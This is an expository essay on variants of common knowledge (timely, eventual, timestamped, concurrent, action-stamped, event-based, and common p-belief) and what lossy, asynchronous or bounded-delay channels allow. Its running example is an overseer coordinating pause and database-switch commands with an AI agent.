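*Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) deals with such cases by giving each pair of parties its own time limits. Its example is a car wash with two washing robots and a dryer. The left robot needs four minutes and the right one six. The dryer must start after both have finished, but no more than five minutes after the first, or the car will have water stains. The left robot may therefore start at most three minutes before the right one and at most seven minutes after it. Each robot has to know that the others will keep to their limits, and because the limits differ from robot to robot, a single fact that all of them come to know is not enough.

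Timely common knowledge therefore consists of one condition for each party, and each condition refers to the others. For the pause command on the five-second link, let s be "the overseer has sent 'pause'". The two conditions are:

- the agent's condition = Kₐ(s, and the overseer's condition will hold within five seconds)
- the overseer's condition = Kₒ(s, and the agent's condition holds now or held earlier).

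The solution is the greatest pair of facts that satisfies both equations. The agent's condition holds once it has received "pause". The overseer's condition holds five seconds after she sends the message, when she can be sure that it has arrived. If each acts as soon as its condition holds, the overseer starts editing when the agent pauses or at most five seconds later.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove that acting at the first such moment is optimal, meaning that no other correct procedure with the same exchange of messages lets anyone act sooner. So if the agent sends no reports, five seconds is the shortest the overseer can safely wait. They also show that if each robot is sure to notice a car within two minutes of its arrival, the robots can keep to their limits even though the arrival may never become common knowledge among them.

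### Acting eventually

When there is no limit on delays, the company can still ask that neither act happens without the other happening at some time. E◇(p) holds if each party knows p at some time during the run, whether past, present or future. Eventual common knowledge, C◇(p), is the greatest solution of

C◇(p) = E◇(p and C◇(p)).

An asynchronous channel is enough for eventual common knowledge. When the overseer sends "switched", she knows that she has sent it, and the agent will eventually know it too. "She has sent 'switched'" therefore implies that both will eventually know it (E◇), so by the induction rule it is eventual common knowledge. She can switch the website at once and leave the agent to close the old database when the message arrives. The company knows that both acts will happen, but not how many orders will go missing in between.

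Procedures of this kind exist even for groups in which some members malfunction. *Fire!* (Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid, 2021) covers groups of machines in which a limited number may break the rules in any way, for example by reporting events that never happened. If one correct machine acts, every correct machine must eventually act, and no correct machine may act unless at least one correct machine has observed a certain trigger.

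Requiring knowledge is too strong here because a machine cannot rule out that its own malfunction produced its records. It therefore never knows that an event took place, or even that it is working correctly. Fruzsa and colleagues replace "machine i knows p" with a condition they call hope: if i is correct, then i knows that "if i is correct, p is true." They show that the machines need eventual common hope, which is again the greatest solution of a fixed-point equation. For this task, it is enough to establish the first level, at which every machine eventually hopes that the trigger has occurred, because eventual common hope then follows.

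An asynchronous channel cannot make a new fact ε-common knowledge, however large ε is. A fact is new here if it would not become ε-common knowledge when no messages arrive. In Theorem 11, Halpern and Moses consider a run in which no message arrives before time t + ε. If p is not ε-common knowledge at time t in that run, then it is not ε-common knowledge at time t in any run with the same starting states and clock readings.

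Suppose a procedure guaranteed that the website switch and the closing of the old database would happen within an hour of each other, and that neither party would act without receiving a message. Take a run in which both act, and consider the last message to arrive before both have done so. Its sender cannot tell whether it has arrived, so the sender would still act if that message, and any after it, took several hours longer. The other party would then have to act within an hour of the sender, before the message arrived. Delaying the earlier messages one by one leads to a run in which both parties act before any message has arrived, which contradicts the assumption that neither would.

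A known limit on the delay changes the result, even if the limit is long. If every text arrives within a day, the parties can have ε-common knowledge with an ε of one day.

### What a lossy channel rules out

Weakening the requirement from "within an hour" to "eventually" does not help if messages can be lost permanently. Theorem 9 of Halpern and Moses again uses the silent run, in which no messages arrive. If p is never ε-common knowledge in the silent run, it is never ε-common knowledge in any run with the same starting states and clock readings. The same holds for eventual common knowledge.

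Their Proposition 10 applies this to the generals. Suppose the generals no longer care when they attack, as long as a general who attacks can be sure the other will attack eventually. If, as before, neither attacks when no messages arrive, then neither general ever attacks.

To prove it, let p be "at least one general has started to attack". A general who attacks knows p, and also knows that the other will eventually attack and therefore know p. By the induction rule, p is eventual common knowledge whenever a general attacks. But nobody attacks in the silent run, so p is never eventual common knowledge there. By Theorem 9, p is therefore never eventual common knowledge in any run.

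The proof of Theorem 9, like that of Theorem 5, removes the delivered messages one by one. This argument does not work for eventual common knowledge over an asynchronous channel, where a general can always wait for a late message.

Texts that may go missing therefore cannot guarantee that the agent will eventually close the old database if the overseer switches the website, unless both would have acted without any texts. If the overseer keeps resending the text and the company knows that a copy will always get through eventually, the channel is asynchronous and the guarantee is possible.

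Some channels fall between these cases. *A Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Solving Stabilizing Agreement* (Cignarale, Felber and Rincon Galeana, 2024) describes two kingdoms that want to merge under one name. A slow dragon in the valley between them eats at most one of their two messengers. The kingdoms cannot settle on a name once and for all, but they can reach a looser agreement in which each may change its choice a finite number of times, as long as both end up using the same name for ever.

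Cignarale and colleagues show that two levels of knowledge are enough for this. If at least one kingdom knows something about the names first proposed, both kingdoms must eventually know that both know it. Each kingdom then uses a rule fixed in advance to choose from the largest set of proposals that it knows both kingdoms know. But a kingdom may never know that its current choice is final.

Giving up certainty also helps. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a randomised procedure for lossy channels that reduces the probability of disagreement to about 1/R in R rounds of messages.

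### Reaching every level without the fixed point

The endless list of levels and the fixed point are equivalent for common knowledge but not for eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show this with two generals who do nothing but acknowledge each other's messages.

Let p be "General A is in favour of attacking". A sends General B a message saying so, B acknowledges it, A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on forever. Suppose every messenger arrives in this run. After the first delivery both generals know p, after the second both know that both know it, and after k deliveries Eᵏ(p) holds. So each level of "everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know … p" is true from the start.

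Yet p is never eventual common knowledge. In the silent run, B never learns what A thinks, so p is not eventual common knowledge there. Theorem 9 extends this result to the run in which every messenger arrives.

The fixed-point equation requires a time at which B knows both p and C◇(p). Since C◇(p) implies every level, B would have to know all the levels at that one time. In the endless exchange, B knows more levels after each delivery but never all of them, because any later messenger might still get lost. Similarly, a clock that runs forever will eventually pass any given hour, but there is no time at which it has passed them all.

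This difference matters because a party has to act on what it knows at the time. Suppose the overseer and the agent will each act once they learn that p is eventual common knowledge. If the overseer learns this and acts, the equation guarantees that at some time the agent will know it too, and so will act. The list does not guarantee this. The generals could keep acknowledging messages forever, with every level on the list true, without it ever being safe to attack.

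The list is also too weak to define ε-common knowledge in general. But Halpern and Moses show that it is equivalent to the fixed point when the fact is stable and each party's view is its complete history.

### Acting by the clock

People who want to act together usually name a time. Halpern and Moses write Eᵀ(p) for "each party knows p when its own clock shows T". Timestamped common knowledge, Cᵀ(p), is the greatest solution of

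Cᵀ(p) = Eᵀ(p and Cᵀ(p)).

Suppose the overseer's clock and the agent's clock differ by at most one second, and both parties know this. The overseer sends a message over the five-second link: "It is 02:00:00 on my clock. Switch at 06:00:00." The message arrives by 02:00:05 on her clock, which is at most 02:00:06 on the agent's. Each party knows, when its own clock shows 02:00:06, that she sent the message and that the other knows this when the other's clock shows the same time. The message is therefore timestamped common knowledge for T = 02:00:06, and also for T = 06:00:00, when both of them act.

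They then act at most one second apart, compared with five seconds when the agent acts on receipt. The message arrives well before 06:00, so its uncertain delay no longer matters and the gap depends only on the difference between their clocks.

Theorem 12 relates timestamped common knowledge to the other states:

- If all clocks always show the same time, then at T it is equivalent to common knowledge.
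- If the clocks are always within ε of each other, then at T on either clock it implies ε-common knowledge.
- If every clock is sure to show T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the agent's machine breaks down at 05:00 and never restarts, its clock never shows 06:00.

Many procedures run in numbered stages, and Halpern and Moses suggest treating the stage number as the clock reading. The overseer and the agent might finish stage 3 at quite different times, but "at the end of stage 3" can still serve as T. This makes timestamped common knowledge possible even on an asynchronous channel, if the agent does not end stage 3 until the overseer's message has arrived. It would not be possible with an ordinary clock, because 06:00 might pass while the message was still on its way. Action-stamped common belief uses the parties' own acts in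 place of clock readings.

For timestamped common knowledge, the endless list and the fixed point are again equivalent. The generals' problem does not arise because each party must know every level at the same reading of its own clock.

The following table shows which states a message can produce for a new fact.

| | Common knowledge | ε-common knowledge | Eventual common knowledge | Timestamped common knowledge |
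|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action it matches | At the same instant | Within ε of each other | Both in the end | At time T on each party's own clock |
| Lossy channel | No | No | No | No |
| Asynchronous channel | No | No | Yes | Only if the "clock" waits for the message, as a stage number can |
| Bounded-delay channel, with slight uncertainty about delays and clocks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the difference between the clocks has a known limit |
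| Bounded-delay channel, with an exactly shared clock and dated messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Common knowledge implies ε-common knowledge for every ε. ε-common knowledge for one ε implies it for any larger ε, and also implies eventual common knowledge. The second and third states are therefore each no harder to obtain than the state to their left.

### What a missing "OK" can do

The row for lossy channels looks hopeless, but it covers only facts that would not reach these states in silence. Halpern and Moses describe a simple procedure that makes use of the exception. Two parties have a lossy link and perfectly synchronised clocks, and they send each other "OK" at regular beats:

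- At beat 0, each party sends "OK".
- At every later beat k, a party that has received k "OK" messages by then sends another. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose the agent and an app on the overseer's phone follow this procedure with a beat of one minute, starting at 02:00. The app sounds an alarm when an "OK" is missing, and we assume she always hears it at once. At 02:01, both parties have received the first "OK" and send another, but the one from her phone goes missing.

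| Time | The agent | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Sends "OK" | Sends "OK" |
| 02:01 | Has one "OK"; sends another | Has one "OK"; sends another, which goes missing |
| 02:02 | Has one "OK" instead of two; sends nothing | Has two; sends another |
| 02:03 | Has two instead of three; sends nothing | Has two instead of three; sends nothing |

Let F be "some 'OK' sent at least a minute ago did not arrive within a minute". F becomes true at 02:02, and the agent knows it immediately. The overseer still thinks F may be false until 02:03, when she infers from the agent's silence that it is true.

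The same thing happens whichever message fails first. The party that should have received it notices at the next beat and sends nothing, so the other party notices one beat later. F therefore implies that both parties know F within a one-minute interval, which is E¹(F) with time measured in minutes. By the induction rule, F implies C¹(F), so the failure of the channel becomes ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one beat.

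This does not contradict Theorem 9, which applies only to facts that are never ε-common knowledge in the silent run. In the silent run of this procedure, the first messages fail, so F is true at 02:01 and is already ε-common knowledge. Successful messages can prevent F from becoming ε-common knowledge, since F is false as long as every "OK" arrives on time.

F never becomes common knowledge in the full sense, even if no message ever arrives. If it did, then by Theorem 5 it would also be common knowledge in the run where every message arrives, which is impossible because F is false in that run.

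Silence is informative here because both parties know when a message is due. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022), in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, trace the idea to Leslie Lamport, who observed that machines with clocks and a limit on message delays can convey information by not sending anything. They point out that silence is informative only if the recipient thought a message might come. If an agent never sends reports, the overseer learns nothing from the absence of one at 02:03.

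What an overseer can learn from silence also depends on what can fail, and *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) sets out rules for this. Suppose the agent must send a warning whenever the database is damaged. If neither the agent nor the link can fail, an overseer who has heard nothing by the time a warning would have arrived knows that the database is undamaged. If either can fail, the overseer knows only that the database is undamaged or that something has failed.

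With reliable links and several monitoring programs, the company can remove this ambiguity. If at most two programs can crash and three are supposed to send a warning, silence from all three shows that at least one working program found nothing to report. This does not help with the overseer's phone, which would miss all three warnings if it had no signal.

The "OK" procedure works without removing the ambiguity. At 02:03 the overseer cannot tell whether the agent's latest "OK" was lost or the agent sent none because one of hers was lost. But she only needs to know F, which is true in both cases.

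The two parties can therefore coordinate on whatever they have agreed that silence means. Suppose they agree to stop work when an "OK" is missing. Then if either stops, the other stops within a minute, even if the link never delivers another message. If the overseer receives no "OK" at 02:03, she knows that the agent will have stopped by 02:04, because either it had already noticed a failure or it will notice at 02:04 that she sent nothing at 02:03.

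They could also agree that a missing "OK" means "switch to the new database". They would then switch within a minute of each other after the first failure, but they would never switch if every message arrived.

The overseer and the agent cannot use the absence of failures in the same way. Suppose they agree to switch at 02:10 if every "OK" has arrived by then. The overseer may have received all of the agent's messages while her own last one went missing, so she switches and the agent doesn't. On a lossy channel, they can therefore guarantee a joint response to failure but not to success. Because a single lost "OK" triggers the response to failure, it makes sense to choose one they can tolerate. For an overseer, the natural choice is to have the agent stop. She can implement this with a lease, which is a permission to act that lapses at a set time unless she renews it.

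## Whether common knowledge needs a shared instant

Strictly speaking, two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because neither can tell exactly when the other felt the handshake. This is so even though both know that they have a deal, and each seems to know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Similarly, *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) points out that internet delays fluctuate, so nothing said for the first time in an online meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. Yet it is hard to see why the participants should not act as if it were.

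Halpern and Moses themselves noticed that the weaker states of shared knowledge explain how people coordinate, but not the intuition that the father's announcement made it common knowledge that a child was muddy. Economists have called this the Halpern–Moses problem since the late 1980s, and Stephen Morris called it a paradox in 2014.

After a video call, people usually assume they have common knowledge of the plan, not just ε-common knowledge. Either this is a harmless mistake, or they have something that the usual definition of common knowledge misses.

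### Acting as if they had it

Halpern and Moses treat the intuition as a mistake that is often safe to make. They consider rules that say what each party believes, given everything in its history. The beliefs may be false. Such a rule is internally knowledge consistent if there is a smaller set of runs that meets two conditions:

- In these runs, everything the parties believe is true.
- Whatever a party experiences in any run at all, it would have experienced exactly the same in one of these runs.

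No party can then ever discover that the actual run is outside the smaller set. For the muddy children, this set contains the runs in which they all take in their father's words at the same instant. If nothing they ever see or hear could show that they didn't, they can assume that his statement is common knowledge.

Suppose the overseer and the agent send a "pause" message with no timestamp over the five-second link, and each treats it as common knowledge from the moment they send or receive it. The smaller set contains the runs in which the message arrives instantly. If it actually takes four seconds, both can keep treating it this way as long as nothing they observe reveals the delay.

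Many things could reveal that "pause" took four seconds to arrive rather than arriving instantly. If the message included the time it was sent, the agent would see the delay on its clock. If the agent reports as soon as it pauses and the report also takes four seconds, the overseer receives it eight seconds after sending "pause". A report takes at most five seconds, so she can work out that "pause" did not arrive instantly. She might also correct an address in the first four seconds and then find that the agent has overwritten it.

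The bigger weakness is that the test depends only on what the parties observe. Suppose the overseer sends "pause" over a lossy channel, the agent never sends reports, and she cannot see the database. If the message is lost, the agent will keep deleting originals, but her assumption that they have common knowledge of "pause" will still pass the test because she will never see anything that contradicts it. The less an overseer can see, the more easily her assumptions pass. The children can reasonably act as if they had common knowledge, because it makes no difference if one hears the father a fraction of a second before another. In the migration, whether this is reasonable depends on what the agent can do before the message reaches it.

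Gonczarowski and Moses raise a related objection to this kind of reasoning in economics. Nobody knows how widely the "as if" assumption holds, and economists have found models in which small uncertainties about timing change the results in surprising ways. Fagin and colleagues returned to the paradox in 1996 and also stressed how much depends on the choice of model.

### Causal order in place of time

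Panangaden and Taylor (1992), in *Concurrent common knowledge*, remove time from the definition. Parties that communicate asynchronously without a shared clock cannot observe whether two events are simultaneous, but they can observe the order of some events. Each party's own events happen in sequence, and a message leaves its sender before it arrives. One event is causally before another if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

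A consistent cut picks one point in each party's history so that every message received before the recipient's point was sent before the sender's point. The points may be hours apart in real time, but no party can tell that they were not simultaneous.

Everyone concurrently knows p, written Eᶜ(p), if each party knows that p holds at some consistent cut of the actual run that passes through the party's present state. Concurrent common knowledge, Cᶜ(p), is the greatest solution of

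Cᶜ(p) = Eᶜ(p and Cᶜ(p)).

A single message can produce concurrent common knowledge if the channel is reliable and delivers messages in the order sent. Suppose a cut passes just after the overseer sends "pause" and just after the agent receives it. At this cut the agent has the message, and each party can recognise its own point on the cut. "The agent has received 'pause'" is therefore concurrent common knowledge.

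This is less useful to the overseer than it sounds. Panangaden and Taylor show that if the delay has no limit and no reply comes, the sender never knows that the message has arrived. The overseer would know only that its arrival is consistent with everything she has seen so far, which is no reason to start editing. The agent is better off because, when it receives "pause", it knows in the ordinary sense that it has the message and that she sent it.

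Concurrent common knowledge suits tasks that depend on the order of events but not on their timing. Suppose several copies of the agent are moving different tables and passing records to each other, and the company wants a backup of the whole migration. One copy sends a marker to each of the others and saves its state. Each of the others does the same when its first marker arrives, before it sends or receives anything else. Since messages between any two copies arrive in the order they were sent, the backup never shows a record as received but not yet sent. If the copies also save the records that were in transit, the company can restart the migration from the backup, even though no two copies saved their states at the same time. Panangaden and Taylor show that actions that must all follow a single consistent cut, or not happen at all, require concurrent common knowledge.

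Concurrent common knowledge does not help when two overseers disagree. If one broadcasts "pause" while the other broadcasts "proceed", both commands can become concurrent common knowledge, yet some copies may carry out "pause" first and others "proceed". Panangaden and Taylor note that timestamped common knowledge can make everyone carry out the commands in the same order, but the known procedures for it make the parties wait longer.

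### The general who lays traps and leaves

For more than 25 years, most researchers on teamwork held that people can act jointly only if they have common belief (common knowledge with "believes" in place of "knows") about what each will do. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives a counterexample.

General Y is on a hill above an enemy camp, with too few soldiers to win alone. She knows that General Z, who has not heard of the enemy, will reach the hill at noon the next day, but she has to leave before then. Following her training, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves one soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and concludes that the plan has failed. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy runs into the traps and loses.

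The two generals defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief in the plan. Before noon Z did not know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 onward Y did not expect Z to come. Each did have the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed Z would attack and would then believe that she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed Y had set the traps and had expected him to attack.

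In a second version, Y sets traps in two places at different times, so checking her beliefs at a single time is not enough. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define action-stamped common belief, Cᵃ(p), using Eᵃ(p), which holds if each party believes p whenever it acts as part of the plan. A party may act several times or never. Cᵃ(p) holds if Eᵃ(p), Eᵃ(Eᵃ(p)) and so on all hold.

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that action-stamped common belief is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. They think any joint behaviour should meet one condition: whenever someone acts as part of the plan, that person believes that everyone does their part when they are supposed to. Two burglars do not meet this condition if they happen to rob the same bank at the same moment, each disabling the half of the alarms that the other has overlooked. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that the condition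 holds throughout a system if and only if it is always action-stamped common belief that everyone does their part.

Suppose that in every run, everyone who acts believes p. Then Eᵃ(p) is true in every run, and a party believes whatever is true in every run, so everyone who acts also believes Eᵃ(p). Repeating this step gives every further level, so Cᵃ(p) holds in every run. Conversely, if Cᵃ(p) holds in every run, so does its first level, which is that everyone who acts believes p. Friedenberg and Halpern expect some readers to find the result obvious, but it is useful to a designer, who only has to secure the first level, although it must hold in every run.

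They illustrate the practical value of action-stamped common belief with a robot at a collapsed building. Rescuers go in and prop up parts of the roof, which makes it more dangerous for them to leave. A robot is due in two or three hours to take the roof apart from outside, but it arrives after almost eight hours. If the robot required common belief, it would refuse to start, because the rescuers might have given up on it by then, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. If it needs only action-stamped common belief, it can begin at once, since the rescuers believed in the plan when they did their part.

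The pause works the same way on an asynchronous channel. The overseer sends "pause" and starts editing only after the agent's report arrives. When she sends the command, she believes that the agent will pause. When the agent pauses, it believes that she will not edit before she has its report. When she edits, she believes that the agent is paused. Between these two actions, she may believe for twenty minutes that her phone is broken, and the plan still works.

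But the robot could rely on the rescuers' earlier beliefs only because the props stayed in place after the rescuers lost hope. When the overseer sends "proceed", she believes that the data is ready, but if the message takes two hours to reach the agent, she may have found more errors by then and gone back to editing. The agent can safely act on the message only if the plan forbids her to edit after sending it, however long it takes to arrive.

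Friedenberg and Halpern's theorem is about what the parties will do, but not why they do it. They accept the philosopher Olle Blomberg's argument that people can act together even if one of them wrongly thinks the others have a different purpose, provided he expects them to act as he needs. For example, the overseer might think the agent pauses only to save computing costs. As long as she is sure it will pause when it should, the two can still carry out the plan together.

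### Knowing as she sends and as it receives

Gonczarowski and Moses also attach knowledge to events, but they require the events to happen, and they keep knowledge in place of belief. Choose for each party an event that the party always notices when it happens, such as sending or receiving a certain message. Write E@(p) for "each party's event happens at some time in this run, and whenever it happens, that party knows p". Their version of common knowledge, written here as C@(p), is E@(p), E@(E@(p)) and so on. It is also the greatest solution of

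C@(p) = E@(p and C@(p)).

Suppose the overseer sends "pause" over an asynchronous channel that is certain to deliver it, and let p be "she sends 'pause' at some time in this run". She knows p when she sends the message, and the agent knows p when it receives it. So p implies E@(p) in every run, and the induction rule still holds, which gives C@(p). When she sends the message, she knows that the agent will know, on receiving it, that she knew p when she sent it, and so on. This requires no clock, acknowledgement or limit on the delay.

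The argument works because sending and receiving co-occur, which means that in every run either both events happen or neither does, however far apart they are. Suppose p is true throughout any run in which one of the events happens. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the events then always come with common knowledge of p, in the new sense, if and only if they co-occur. For a message, this means that delivery must be certain.

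The question of exactly when p becomes common knowledge under this definition has two answers. One is that C@(p) is a fact about the whole run, so it has no starting time. The other is that common knowledge arises at different times for different parties, here at 02:00 for the overseer and on receipt of the message for the agent.

The main example is about two generals who want to attack at sundown if conditions are right. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and each wants to avoid preparing in vain, attacking alone or attacking in bad conditions. Around noon, General A learns whether conditions will be right. She can send General B an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

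In the ordinary sense, A's news doesn't become common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. But suppose A sends the emissary only if conditions will be right. A starts preparing when he leaves, and B starts when he arrives. If he leaves at noon and sundown is at six, B has at least four hours to prepare. Let p be "conditions will be right, and the emissary leaves and arrives at least an hour before sundown". His departure guarantees p, and his departure and arrival co-occur. So p is common knowledge between A as he leaves and B as he arrives, and both can prepare safely. While he is travelling, A is already preparing for an attack that B has not heard about.

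Gonczarowski and Moses extend this to a family of games in which a failed attack has a payoff of minus infinity and the generals may learn and communicate in many different ways. Such a game has an equilibrium in which the generals ever attack exactly when the corresponding p can be common knowledge, in the new sense, between some two events. In one of these games, a message takes 50 or 51 periods to arrive, and its sender must commit to the attack by period 49, before the other general can have heard anything.

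The overseer's choice of p matters because p must be true at both events. "The agent is paused" is false when she sends "pause", so it cannot be common knowledge between her as she sends the command and the agent as it receives the command. In a similar example from Gonczarowski and Moses, a message leaves on a rainy Monday and arrives on a sunny Tuesday. "It rains today" can have probability 1 for the sender and 0 for the recipient, and both probabilities can be common knowledge between them.

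When the overseer sends "pause", she can therefore conclude that the agent will receive the command and pause, and that the agent will then know she knew this. When the agent receives the command, it can conclude that she knew it would pause. She can't tell from either conclusion when she can start editing, so she still has to wait as before.

Sending and reading the agent's report are a better pair of events. Suppose "pause" may get lost, but the agent's reports always arrive and the overseer always reads them. Then the sending and the reading co-occur, and the agent is paused at both times because it waits for "proceed". "The agent is paused" is therefore common knowledge between the agent as it reports and the overseer as she reads the report. One of Gonczarowski and Moses's games has the same structure. In it, a general whose own messages may arrive too late attacks only after receiving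 the other's reply, which takes two or three periods. Dependable delivery in one direction is enough if the risky act waits for the message that comes from that direction.

### When "pause" goes missing

Both event-based definitions allow for any delay, but they differ when messages can get lost. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition constrains a party only if it acts, while Gonczarowski and Moses's requires every party's event to take place. In Ariel Rubinstein's email game, two players exchange confirmations that may get lost. Gonczarowski and Moses say that action-stamped common belief therefore holds in this game, but their own notion does not.

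The difference appears in the simplest version of the example, where the overseer sends "pause" and the agent pauses if it receives the message.

| Fact | Can "pause" get lost? | Action-stamped common belief? | Common knowledge between her as she sends and the agent as it receives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sends "pause" | No | Yes | Yes |
| She sends "pause" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent pauses at some time | No | Yes | Yes |
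| The agent pauses at some time | Yes | Only if she wrongly rules out a loss | No |

In the second row, everyone who acts believes that the overseer sends "pause", so that fact is action-stamped common belief. If the message is lost, the agent never acts, so its beliefs do not matter. The fact is action-stamped common belief even on a night when she sends nothing, because nobody acts. Gonczarowski and Moses's version fails even on a night when the message arrives, because she did not know when she sent it that it would arrive.

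The overseer cares about the last row. Friedenberg and Halpern say that generals can reach action-stamped common belief without training for the situation, as long as messages are sure to arrive. Because beliefs can be false, an overseer who trusts her phone too much may also have this common belief while the agent keeps deleting originals.

Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider it a defect that their notion fails on lossy channels. When messages can be lost, the useful consequences of common knowledge fail too, so they argue that no notion that still holds there should be called common knowledge.

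### A solution or a different question

Their definition of common knowledge at a pair of events, C@(p), is closely related to eventual common knowledge, C◇(p). Suppose C@(p) holds for some pair of events. Each party knows both p and C@(p) at its own event, so C◇(p) follows by the induction rule for eventual common knowledge. Conversely, suppose C◇(p) holds, and let each party's event be that it knows both p and C◇(p). The fixed-point equation implies that both events happen in this run, and that neither ever happens in a run without the other. So C@(p) holds for those events.

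A fact is therefore common knowledge in the new sense, for some choice of events, exactly when it is eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses's theorem about eventual common knowledge on lossy channels applies to both kinds of common knowledge. The new definition also specifies when the parties know, so p can include a deadline, such as the generals' hour before sundown.

It also preserves one of the best-known consequences of common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that Aumann's result about people with the same prior probabilities still holds if their current probabilities are common knowledge at their respective events, as long as the fact in question does not change over time. No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for Aumann's result. The proof is therefore good evidence that they have found something people could reasonably mean by common knowledge, rather than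 a weaker state with the same name.

The new definition also fits the handshake. If neither person can shake hands without the other feeling it, the two experiences co-occur, and a gap of a few milliseconds between them makes no difference. The definition fits the video call only if everyone is sure to hear everything. If the sound may have cut out for one participant, the others face the problem of lost messages again.

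The definition also covers some odd cases. Gonczarowski and Moses's most extreme example comes from *Back to the Future Part II*, in which Doc Brown sends a letter in 1885 that a courier delivers to Marty McFly in 1955. The contents are common knowledge between Doc as he sends the letter and Marty as he receives it, although Doc died decades before it arrived. Gonczarowski and Moses conclude that simultaneity was never essential to common knowledge. Someone who thinks of common knowledge as a state two people are in together could reply that the definition describes something else.

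Both views are compatible with the impossibility theorems, which still hold under the new definition. Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of them for their own model, and parties that must act at the same instant still need common knowledge in the old sense. So the new definition explains most of the intuition behind the paradox, but it doesn't let the overseer do anything she couldn't do before.

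None of these definitions makes up for a link that may lose messages in both directions. The generals need certainty because a failed attack is treated as infinitely bad. Gonczarowski and Moses show that if a failed attack does only finite harm, a similar result holds when each general just has to assign a high enough probability to the relevant facts at the chosen event.

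## What high probability can replace

If only one party switches to the new database, the company loses some orders, but the loss is finite. The overseer therefore doesn't need to be certain that the agent will switch too. Suppose a joint switch is worth 1 to her, switching alone is worth −M, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. If she thinks the agent will switch with probability x, her expected payoff from switching is x − (1 − x)M, which is positive when x is greater than M/(M + 1). If switching alone is ten times as bad as a joint switch is good, she needs to be about 91% sure that the agent will switch.

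The agent makes the same calculation about the overseer. So the probability she gives to the agent switching depends on how likely she thinks the agent is to expect her to switch, which restarts the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, dealt with these levels by replacing "knows" with "gives probability at least p to". In this section, p is a probability, and f and g are facts. A party p-believes f if it gives f a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

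Again, an equivalent definition avoids the endless list. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, call a fact p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. A fact f is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident fact g is true and everyone p-believes f whenever g is true. If p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

A single text can produce common p-belief even if texts sometimes go missing. Suppose the overseer sends "ready" when the new database has passed its final check, each text has a 1% chance of going missing, and she expects no reply. Let g be "she sent 'ready' and it arrived". Whenever g is true, the agent is certain of it and the overseer gives it a probability of 0.99, so g is 0.99-evident. Whenever the text arrives, the overseer and the agent therefore have common 0.99-belief that the database is ready.

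The probability doesn't shrink at each level, from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 and so on, because every level follows from g, and she gives g a probability of 0.99.

The exact wording of the definition matters more for probable belief than for knowledge. Someone who knows f and knows g also knows "f and g", but two facts can each have a probability of 0.9 while their conjunction has a probability of only 0.8. Definitions that are equivalent for knowledge can therefore differ greatly when "believes with probability p" replaces "knows", as Morris (1999) shows in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*.

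Common p-belief is also harder to obtain when each party relies on its own measurement. The following example adapts one from Kajii and Morris to the migration. The overseer and the agent each have a gauge showing the database load as a percentage. All loads are equally likely, and given one party's reading, the other's is equally likely to be anywhere within one point of it. Both gauges now show about 10%. Is it common 0.9-belief that both readings are below 50%?

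It is not, because no suitable 0.9-evident fact exists. Suppose there were one, g. It could not be true when a reading was above 50%, so there would be some highest reading that either party could have while g was true. A party with that reading would think the other's reading equally likely to be higher or lower. If the other's reading was higher, g would be false, so this party would give g a probability of at most one half, which is less than the required 0.9.

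The same argument rules out any p above one half, and making the gauges more accurate doesn't help unless they agree exactly. The parties can avoid the problem by using only one gauge. If the overseer reads hers and texts the agent the result, they are back to the case of a single message.

### When confirmations make things worse

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that confirmations can prevent parties from acting at all, although it seems that the two parties here could only gain by confirming the text. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, present a version with generals, and its payoffs also fit the database switch.

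Suppose the database fails its final check on one night in five. If it passes, the overseer's phone sends "ready". From then on, the phone and the agent's system automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, independently of the others. At 06:00 each party decides whether to switch, and its payoff depends on what happens:

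- It gets 1 if both parties switch and the database passed the check.
- It gets −10 if it switches alone, or if it switches when the database failed the check.
- It gets 0 if it does not switch, whatever the other party does.

The possible cases form a chain, as in the earlier examples.

| What happened | Probability | Who cannot tell this case from the one below it |
|---|---|---|
| The database failed the check, so no messages were sent | 0.2 | The agent |
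| "Ready" went missing | 0.008 | The overseer |
| The agent's first confirmation went missing | 0.00792 | The agent |
| The overseer's reply to it went missing | 0.00784 | The overseer |
| The agent's second confirmation went missing | 0.00776 | The agent |
| And so on | | |

Consider an overseer whose phone has sent "ready" and received nothing. Write ε for the chance that a message goes missing. Either "ready" went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message was the one that went missing is therefore

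ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This probability is more than one half for every ε above zero, and about 0.503 when ε is 0.01. The same formula applies to either party at any later stage, because a reply can be lost only if the party's own last message arrived.

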